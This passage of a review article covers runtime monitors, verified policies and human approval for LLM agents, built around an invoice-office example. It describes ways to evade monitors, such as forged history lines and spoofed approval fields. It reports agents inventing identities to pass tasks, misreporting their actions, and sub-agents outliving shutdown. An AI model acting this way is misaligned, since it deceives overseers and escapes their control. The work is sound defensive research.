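| Ash, then Ash | Second refused | Allowed |

Under the new ledger, paying Ash first uses up permission 1, the only one that covers Birch. The widened policy therefore breaks a legitimate task and also lets the agent pay Ash twice. Comparing the policies one request at a time would miss both problems. At the start of the task, each ledger allows a payment to Ash or Birch and nothing else, so a solver would report them as equivalent. A single test run that paid Birch first would also succeed.

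A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would fix this case but not the general problem. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to Ash or Birch, and another allows a single payment to Ash or Cedar Supplies. The agent pays Ash. If the monitor counts the payment against the first permission, the agent can no longer pay Birch. If it counts the payment against the second, the agent can no longer pay Cedar Supplies. The right choice depends on a request that has not arrived yet. Barth and Mitchell proved this for digital-rights licences in 2006. Shivakumar and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, kept the simple first-match rule and looked for a way to certify changes under it.

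A change preserves workflows if every sequence of actions that the old policy allowed is still allowed. There may be far too many sequences to check one by one, so Agenra uses a simulation, which is a relation between states of the old ledger and states of the new one. First, the relation must include the pair of unused ledgers. Second, whenever two states are related and the old ledger has enough left for an action, the new ledger must also have enough left for it, and the two resulting states must be related. If both conditions hold, the new policy can match the old one step by step for as long as the task lasts.

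Raising a quota is the simplest case. Suppose the old ledger allows one payment to Ash and the new one allows two, and call two states related if the agent has made the same number of payments in each. Both ledgers start at zero, and both allow a first payment, which moves them to one. The old ledger then allows no more payments, so the new one has nothing left to match, and the relation certifies the change. The Ash and Birch change fails at the second step. After a payment to Ash, the old ledger still allows a payment to Birch and the new one does not, so no relation can satisfy the conditions.

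Some edits always have a simulation, and Agenra recognises these from their structure: adding a permission at the end, raising a quota, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same action. For other changes with finite quotas, ordinary Python code proposes a relation and Lean checks it. Mistakes in the Python code are harmless because Lean rejects any relation that does not satisfy the conditions. A check typically takes about a tenth of a second.

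Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test this, including all 24 orderings of a ledger with four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence to establish which revisions preserved existing workflows. Of the 21 that did, the structural rules certified 16 and the checked relations certified the other five. Neither method certified any of the remaining 30, and the researchers replayed a lost workflow for each. The researchers chose the revisions themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on changes that companies make in practice. Agenra treats a failed check as inconclusive rather than as proof of a loss, because a harmless change may have no relation that the method can find.

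A certified change can still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. It reads the report, runs a tool called Sanitize that selects the public fields, looks up Alice's address in a designated directory, and sends the result after a reviewer has approved that exact message. Raising the quota for address lookups from one to two preserves every workflow and lets the agent double-check the address. Raising the quota for sending from one to two also preserves every workflow, and Agenra certifies both changes. But the second change lets the agent get a fresh approval and send the report again, which the task forbids. The simulation could not reveal this because it checks only that the new ledger allows everything the old one did, and not what else it allows.

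Safety therefore has to be checked separately. Agenra has an analyser that tries every sequence of tool calls, results and approvals up to a chosen length. With one send allowed, it found no violation in sequences of up to eight events, and with two allowed, it found the second send. The running time rises steeply with length, from 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events to 154 seconds for those of up to eight, with about 185 times as many steps to examine. Sending the report takes at least six events, so the search covers little more than one completed task. For the invoice office, this would be enough to examine a single payment but not a month of them.

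The analyser and the live monitor run the same Lean functions, and many of the proofs are about those functions directly. This removes the common weakness of proving something about a design and then writing the program separately. Agenra's run-time overhead is small. Tasks of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, up to twice as long as with an unverified Python version. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, also comes with machine-checked proofs.

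Tests with live agents provide less support for Agenra. Under fixed attacks, one model, Qwen, sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attempts without protection and in none with either Agenra or a check the researchers wrote by hand. Qwen finished its task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs, with or without a guard. In another test, no attacks on Claude models succeeded, even without a guard. Agenra's advantage over a handwritten guard is that it can check changes to a policy.

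### What the proofs leave to trust

The proofs about Agenra's Lean core protect the office only if the surrounding Python code also works correctly. That code translates the policy into the form Lean uses, passes each proposed call to Lean, and then runs the tool, but Shivakumar and colleagues have not proved any of it correct. If it translated "once" as "unlimited", or ran a call with different values from the ones Lean had checked, the office could lose money even though every theorem remained true. The barrier between the agent and the monitor is also a check within the Python process, and does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If an agent can run its own programs, it needs a sandbox for the monitor to meet Anderson's requirement of being tamper-proof.

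The monitor also relies on descriptions of what each tool does. In one of the Agenra experiments, the researchers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the description did not mention. The invoice office would have the same problem if its payment tool also wrote the latest payment's account number to the supplier register and the tool's description omitted this. A policy that protects the register would not help, because the description would not list any change to it.

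Labels carry a similar risk. Agenra proves that confidential data can reach an outgoing message only through a step designated as trusted to release it, such as Sanitize. But the monitor is configured to mark whatever Sanitize produces as public. If Sanitize leaves a bank account number in the text, the message is sent as public with the number still in it. The directory that supplies Alice's address is a weak point for the same reason as the supplier register.

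Requirements that nobody wrote down are harder to find. Agenra's original policy for the report required a public message to Alice but did not require that the message come from Sanitize, so unrelated public text would have passed. When the researchers later replayed calls agents had proposed during testing, this policy admitted five that it should have refused. They added a rule that the message must come from Sanitize, but it checks only the last step, so an agent can still pass an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result. Preventing this requires another rule, which the researchers describe but did not include in the policy for their main results.

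The model in a proof may also differ from the system a company runs. In April 2026, Dyad, an open-source tool for building applications, doubled its agent's free allowance from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the change. In a test with two chats, enumeration confirmed that the new quota allowed 2,047 message sequences, including all 63 that the old one allowed. However, Dyad gives back the allowance when a message fails and resets it after a time, and Agenra's model omits both behaviours. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore limit the result to successful messages, sent one after another, before any reset.

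Agentproof's checks depend on the software that extracts the graph. Xavier and colleagues tested this software on 27 small examples, and it found every node and edge. But for one of the frameworks, LangGraph, it recognises a human step by looking for "human" in the step's name. It would classify a step called `manager_sign_off` as a language model and raise a false alarm. Worse, a step called `human_review` that actually runs a language model would presumably count as a person, and a workflow with no human approval would pass. Xavier and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could exploit the checks. They suggest that the most reliable remedy is for developers to mark human steps explicitly.

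The running system must also match the proofs' assumptions about timing. Agenra's proofs assume that the monitor finishes each call before starting the next, and the program enforces this with a lock. If the office ran two payment agents on separate machines, each with its own ledger, both could find one unused payment for the same invoice and pay it, even though each monitor followed its verified rules exactly. To prevent this, the agents would have to share one ledger and take turns using it.

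## Checking actions while agents run

Before an agent in the invoice office calls a tool, the monitor checks the tool's name, the values the agent would pass to it, and the record of earlier steps. It can then allow, block or change the call, or escalate it to a person.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that makes the monitor look), a check (conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply) and an enforcement (the response). The office might write this one:

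```
rule @unknown_account
trigger
    pay
check
    !account_in_register
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the payment agent proposes a payment, the monitor checks whether the account is in the register. If it isn't, a person decides whether to allow the payment. The rule could instead have the monitor stop the task, run a substitute action such as putting the payment on hold, or send the model the rule it broke and prompt it for a new action.

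These checks take very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating its conditions took 1.11 milliseconds for a household agent and 2.83 for an agent that writes code. Whole runs lasted about 10 seconds for the household agent and 25 for the coding agent. A rule causes a noticeable delay only when it has to wait for a person or another model.

In a simulated household, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules it carried out none, and it still completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the dangers, so the result shows that the language can express the right rules, but not that an engineer would think of them in advance. The researchers also inspected the 333 programs flagged by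 the handwritten rules for the coding agent and judged 58 harmless.

Rules written by a model did less well. OpenAI's o1 was given a tenth of the risky coding cases, and the rules it wrote caught 87.26% of the rest. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. A household rule was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

### A proved filter with a model at its input

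Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do most of the work before the agent starts. A language model turns a security request in plain English into a Python function, which serves as the policy, and a list of constraints that the function must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

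```
{preconditions}  policy  {postconditions}
```

A successful proof means that if the preconditions hold when the function starts, the postconditions will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the verifier reports the errors and the model revises its work, up to a fixed number of rounds. For the invoice office, a postcondition might state that the function returns "deny" whenever `approved` is false.

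While the agent runs, the finished function filters each proposed action, and nothing needs to be proved again. But the function needs a value for `approved`, and the agent's data may be unstructured messages and documents. In their experiments, Miculicich and colleagues used a language model to extract the values, a step the proof does not cover. If the hidden text in an invoice included "approved by the bookkeeper on Monday", the model might set `approved` to true. The function would then allow the payment, and the proof would still hold. The office can prevent this by having the harness read approvals from a database that only the bookkeeper can change.

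The researchers tried four responses to a violation. The system could end the whole task, block the action and continue with the rest of the plan, return no result so that the agent has to reconsider, or name the broken rule and ask for a new plan. Continuing is risky if later steps depend on the blocked action.

### What the past can settle

Rules for a live monitor usually look backwards. In temporal logic, `O a` means that a is true now or was true at some earlier step, so the office's approval rule becomes:

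```
G (pay -> O approve)
```

The monitor can decide whether a payment satisfies this rule as soon as an agent proposes it, because only approvals already on record count. A version with a time limit, `O[0,24] approve`, accepts only an approval from the last 24 hours.

A monitor can enforce a safety rule for a whole run by refusing each forbidden step, but it cannot predict whether the run will end well. Suppose a scheduled payment has the wrong amount. The payment agent cancels it, which the policy allows, and prepares a corrected one. The new payment needs approval from the bookkeeper, who is on leave, so the monitor blocks it and the supplier goes unpaid. Both of the monitor's decisions followed the policy. When the agent cancelled the first payment, the record was the same as in a run where the bookkeeper was at work, so no rule based only on the record could have distinguished the two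 runs.

In their review, Dantas and colleagues found run-time monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches, not a whole plan. AgentSpec has this limitation because it checks only the steps so far and the next action.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) adds a forecast. Its monitor describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each situation led to each of the others in recorded runs. In the paper's stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from one situation, which gives a probability of 16.85%. The monitor also adds one to the count of every possible step, so that a step missing from the recordings is not given a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model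 in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the present one.

The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe situation, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. Suppose someone in the invoice office changes a supplier's account number. In 70% of recorded steps from there, a clerk confirmed the change, which ended the danger. In 10% nothing happened, and in 20% an agent queued a payment. Half of the queued payments went out, and an agent withdrew the other half, which led back to the unconfirmed change. If u is the probability that money eventually goes to the unconfirmed account, then:

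```
u = 0.1u + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5u)
u = 0.125
```

The probability of staying safe is therefore 87.5%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would warn as soon as the account changed, before any agent had proposed a payment. Once a payment is in the queue, the probability falls to about 44%.

For household tasks, Wang and Wei used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and added each of the monitor's warnings to its prompt, which the agent was free to ignore. Unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it had without the monitor. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

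The researchers also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose software combines neural networks with handwritten logic and contains no language model. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. But the warning time varied greatly between the seven scenarios, and in one it was a hundredth of a second, too late to act. Stricter thresholds raised the maximum warning time to 38.66 seconds.

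Wang and Wei prove that the forecast is probably close to the truth if the monitor has learned from enough runs. They used only 30 runs per driving scenario, far fewer than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not apply to those results. The forecast also relies on future runs resembling the recorded ones. A prompt injection could lead an agent into behaviour that no earlier run contained, and the learned probabilities would then be of little use.

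### False alarms and forged history

A rule that applies to every agent would save each office from writing its own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five such rules, which require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, spends money, sends data out or changes a device or configuration. The researchers did not run any agents but applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads to a harmful action.

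The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, where the agent is supposed to make payments, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

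Much of the problem comes from the recordings. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. The condition "approved earlier" is therefore always false, and the rule about money flags every payment. τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, has a simulated customer who answers the agent. In 52.5% of its recorded runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. An office that records its approvals should therefore have a false-alarm rate below 29.3%, though the study does not measure how far below.

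In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, so a person might have had time to step in. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, and in the rest no rule fired.

A more specific rule can use the history better. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the recipient's account appears among the past transactions. In the attack, it appears only in the text of an email. This rule separates them:

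```
G (pay(p) -> O known(p))
```

One rule allows a payment to an account only if that account has already appeared in the account data as a sender or recipient. In the banking tasks, this rule raised false alarms in 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about spending money, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, though the researchers also found fewer false alarms across 700 runs with other models. The rule would still flag the first payment to any new supplier.

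An attacker can also forge the history. The monitor recognised known accounts by their format, such as the word "recipient" followed by an account number. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line in that format, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94.0% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The hidden line in the invoice could do the same even if no agent believed it, because the monitor would count the account as known as soon as the line entered the record.

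The researchers fixed this by counting an account as known only if a lookup that the agent had actually made returned it. The planted lines then had no effect, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. Tests without an attacker would not have revealed the difference, because both versions of the rule gave identical results in those runs. The fix still relies on the source of the lookup, which in the invoice office is the supplier register.

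### When the facts change after the check

A check can also go out of date before the action happens. For example, the bookkeeper might withdraw an approval after the monitor has checked it but before the money leaves. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this problem with 16 kinds of operation on a real database. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. With more natural timing, the share was at most 0.2%. The gap is usually harmless, but an attacker who can control the timing could exploit it.

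The database can solve this by checking and writing in one step. One method, a version check, refuses the write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. In the tests it let no unsafe write through, but it blocked the action in 80% of cases where the change was harmless, such as an added audit note. The database can instead recheck only the conditions that matter, such as whether the approval still stands and the invoice is unpaid. In the tests this stopped every unsafe write that its conditions covered and blocked nothing after harmless changes.

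However, when Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that the precise conditions did not cover, including an expired approval, the precise check missed all five. The version check caught three of them because it reacts to any change in the record. A payment system might therefore use a version check where unknown dangers are worse than delays, and precise conditions where records change constantly for harmless reasons.

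The harness should also keep the version number itself. When the check used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a number that happened to match the changed record.

### The verifier tax

After a monitor blocks a bad payment, the office still needs the agent to pay the bill properly. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often agents complete a task without breaking a rule. It tested two small open models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, with 2,970 runs across three arrangements. In the first, the harness ran each tool call immediately. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that could reject a call and explain why. One verifier had only general instructions, while the other also had the benchmark's written rules, such as confirming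 a customer's identity before changing a booking.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the safe success rate in brackets. The last column shows how many times more text the models processed with a verifier than without one.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) | 2.7 to 2.8 times |
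| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) | 2.0 to 2.2 times |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting. They attribute the low rates to poor recovery, since agents completed about 21% of airline tasks after a block and almost none of the retail ones. They call the extra computing and longer runs the "verifier tax".

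The overhead is clear from the table, but the evidence that blocking actions causes tasks to fail is weaker. Safe success was also close to zero without a verifier, and adding one sometimes raised it. The models also failed most tasks that the verifier never interrupted. Runs with a verifier succeeded 21.3% of the time when they had neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7% when they had only rejections, and 7.7% when they had both. GPT-OSS-20B's near-zero recovery in retail is based on only three runs.

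Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed retail tasks broke a rule even with the verifier in place, mainly because the model invented identifiers. Such inventions made up over 93% of its retail violations. In one run without a verifier, the simulated customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this and opened an account. The agent completed the task and earned full marks without establishing who the customer was.

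A verifier that reads only text is unlikely to catch this, because an invented postcode looks like a real one. The harness accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs, so the verifier must have missed the violations in most of the unsafe successes. The 94.1% figure probably describes the violations it could recognise. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary software check that would reject any identifier not found in an earlier tool result, but they have not tested it. In the invoice office, a similar check would stop an agent from making up an approval number to fill a required field.

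### Gates that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026), Reddy, Challaram and Basu reported a more encouraging result on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Without protection, 78% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini left the database in the wrong state with no error message. The researchers added four gates, short pieces of code that read the database before a change and reject the call if it breaks a particular rule. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat test with three times as many runs.

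Most of the gain came from a gate that checked whether the customer was entitled to cancel a booking. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. In one task, a customer lied to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them did so in at most one, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's account. By contrast, only 2 of the 42 calls that the baggage-rules gate blocked were real violations.

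To check actions, Sah and colleagues used a small model that read the conversation, while Reddy and colleagues used fixed code and the actual records. Reddy and colleagues also judged success by the final state of the database, so an agent could skip an identity check and still succeed. Sah and colleagues counted skipping the check as unsafe.

The effect of blocking a violation also depended on its type. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so blocking it removes a cause of failure, and sometimes the task only requires the agent to refuse. An invented identity can lead to the correct final state, in which case blocking it turns a success into a failure unless the agent finds a legitimate way to finish. An office should therefore expect better results from a gate that blocks payments to the wrong supplier, but one that blocks invented approval numbers might at first reduce the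 number of bills paid, even though it makes the system safer.

Stronger models may still benefit from gates. GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of the airline tasks without them and 71.6% with them, though the researchers ran this comparison only once. In the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, the gates did not improve results. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, and did not check whether a firmer prompt would have worked as well. If a gate crashes, their software lets the call through, which is a poor choice for payments because anyone who can crash the gate can get past it.

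An agent may not recover after a gate correctly blocks its action. In one task, the agent was repeatedly blocked and failed all five attempts. A more specific rejection message can reduce unsafe retries. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in situations where no retry was safe. The models tried again in 48.2% of cases when told only that the record's version had changed, but in 1.6% when told which condition had failed and its current value.

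Gates as unreliable as the baggage one should warn the agent instead of blocking its action. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested checks on 9,930 shell commands, some valid and some with deliberate errors. Checking that the program exists and that the command is well formed never rejected a valid command. It caught half of the invalid ones, because Althoubi built the test so that those two kinds of error made up half of them. Adding a check on each command's options raised detection to 95.8%, but it also rejected 10% of valid commands because the help pages do not list every option. Skipping the most ambiguous options cut this to 7% without missing any more errors. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only when an exact check fails and warning the agent when the options look wrong. The checks took about 2.55 milliseconds per command.

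The form of an action also affects whether software can check it. Althoubi found that when a file had shifted by one line, edits that referred to line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced either worked or failed with an error. The invoice office could likewise have its agents request payment of "invoice 4471 from Ash" instead of "row 12 of the spreadsheet". If someone inserts a row, the monitor can still find the right invoice, whereas a request for row 12 would pay a different one without an error.

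## Human approval and monitoring

The last step in the invoice office's rule for unknown accounts is to send the payment to a person for review. Whether that person stops a fraud depends on what they see, how much time they have, and how many similar requests they have already approved that day.

### Four jobs for people

People can approve single actions, approve the policy, watch the agents live with the power to stop them, or review the records afterwards. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds for single actions, depending on how much the screen showed. The other times in this table are approximate.

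| Job | What the person sees | Time | What they can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One proposed tool call | 16 to 39 seconds | All harm from that action |
| Approving the policy | A rule change, ideally with examples of its effects | Minutes to hours per change | All harm from the change, until agents start using it |
| Watching live | A stream of actions and alerts | As long as the agents run | The remaining steps, plus any finished ones that are reversible |
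| Reviewing records | Logs and finished work | Minutes to hours per run | Only reversible harm, such as a deleted file with a backup |

Approving a policy is efficient because one decision covers thousands of actions, but a mistake also affects all of them. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, an agent that runs into a limit can propose a policy change, and a person gives final approval. AWS Greenlight and the policy solvers can help that person see what the change would newly allow, which they need to know before deciding.

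A person monitoring agents live needs a way to stop every agent involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them. It recommends that a shutdown signal pass automatically to all sub-agents, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. Stopping agents quickly also depends on someone noticing the problem early, and the UK's AI Security Institute took three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions.

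Reviewing records is even slower, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. Reviewers can use records to find which supplier received a fraudulent payment and which rule to fix, but they cannot take back data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

In practice, people mix these jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers restricted the agents beforehand, planned the work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so practices at other workplaces may differ.

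Planning together falls between approving a policy and approving single actions, and it seems to help. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people test four ways of supervising an agent on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan, but those people were not much better at stopping such an action once it appeared on screen.

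### Binding an approval to one action

An approval should cover one exact action. Otherwise, the action a person approves may differ from the one the software carries out. In the invoice office, the monitor could store each approval in this form:

```
action:       pay(invoice 4471, Ash, account ending 2093, £4,000)
approved by:  bookkeeper
expires:      17:00 today
uses left:    1
```

The harness fixes the tool and every value in the call, then holds the call while the bookkeeper decides. If the bookkeeper approves, the monitor stores those values. When the call reaches the payment function, the monitor compares it with the stored approval, and the call goes back for a new decision if any value differs, even by a penny. If everything matches, the monitor sets the remaining uses to zero and releases the payment in a single step, so two agents cannot use the same approval. Agenra's approvals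 also work only once, whereas a value confirmed in PerMIT stays approved for that tool.

If the bank's confirmation never arrives, the agent cannot retry the payment because its one-time approval has already been used. The office has to find out whether the first payment went through before anyone approves another. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the double payment that a retry could cause. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff between agents.

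The information on the approval screen should come from records the agent did not write. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was using an agent to order food. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. This happened even though nobody was attacking the system. In the invoice office, the screen should take the account number from the held call, the supplier's name from the register and the delivery date from the warehouse. If the screen also includes the agent's explanation, it should label that explanation as the agent's.

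An accurate description of one tool call may still omit how earlier calls produced the data being sent. Suppose the office lets an agent send its auditor only summary totals. A request to send `report.csv` to the auditor looks fine unless the approval screen shows that an earlier step built the file from full invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen for this case. A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call, and each new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, much as labels combine under the join rule. The screen quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact call, and adds a sentence about the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence.

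The researchers compared this screen with three others. Each of 80 volunteers used one screen to make 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
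| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain, because after adjustment the data were compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests overall.

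### How people respond to repeated requests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Psychologists studied it in other kinds of automation long before LLM agents existed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect it to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires. They support this partly with early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so the long-term effect on people who supervise agents is still uncertain.

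The short-term problem has better evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

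In a controlled trial, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

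Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of harmful requests even with the most basic screen. Their only task was to review requests, and half of those requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how an office would use an agent. However, the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose.

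Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often. In effect, they have moved from approving actions to watching the agent as it works. Anthropic warns that such monitoring requires enough skill and attention to notice when an agent drifts off course, and is much less likely to work with several agents at once.

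Live supervision can also distract people from other things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed 16 tasks on manipulative websites, eight alone and eight while supervising an agent. Hossain and colleagues call the result mixed, because supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

A better display can help people find errors in an agent's finished work faster without making their reviews much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. With the original display, 10 of 12 attempts to compare the price of aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard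 deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Many people who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants, but an office should not take a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the work is correct.

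### How many reviewers an alert system needs

Suppose a large company's agents take 10,000 consequential actions an hour, 10 of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

```
real alerts:    10 × 0.90      =    9
false alarms:   9,990 × 0.02   ≈  200
total:          9 + 200        =  209 alerts an hour
review time:    209 × 2 min    =  418 minutes ≈ 7 reviewers
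```

Only about 4% of the alerts are real. Each reviewer handles 30 alerts an hour, of which one or two are real, so approving everything would seem right nearly all the time. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2%, the result is very different:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms an hour | Total alerts | Share that are real | Reviewers at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 209 | 4% | 7 |
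| 0.2% | 20 | 29 | 31% | 1 |

Harmful actions are so rare that reviewers spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only one alert an hour. This would be worthwhile because, at a 90% catch rate, one harmful action an hour goes unseen with either false-alarm rate.

These staffing figures are also too low because they assume that reviewers never pause and that alerts arrive evenly. If each reviewer spends 45 minutes of every hour on alerts, the company needs ten people at the higher false-alarm rate and two at the lower one.

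Reviewers also make mistakes. If they matched Hossain and colleagues' volunteers using the best screen, they would approve about two of the nine harmful actions that the monitor flagged each hour. Including the one that the monitor missed, about three of the ten harmful actions would go through. At the higher false-alarm rate, reviewers would also refuse about 28 legitimate actions an hour. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, nearly nine of the ten harmful actions would go through, even with the desk staffed as the calculation required.

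Without a monitor to choose which actions to check, the company would need 333 reviewers at two minutes per action. The invoice office handles only 1,000 invoices a month, so checking every payment for two minutes would take about 33 hours a month. A person can therefore approve each payment, provided that the agents do not also ask for approval every time they open a file.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a system sends a reviewer more than they can handle. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C, then becomes less reliable. At review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

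```
r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))
```

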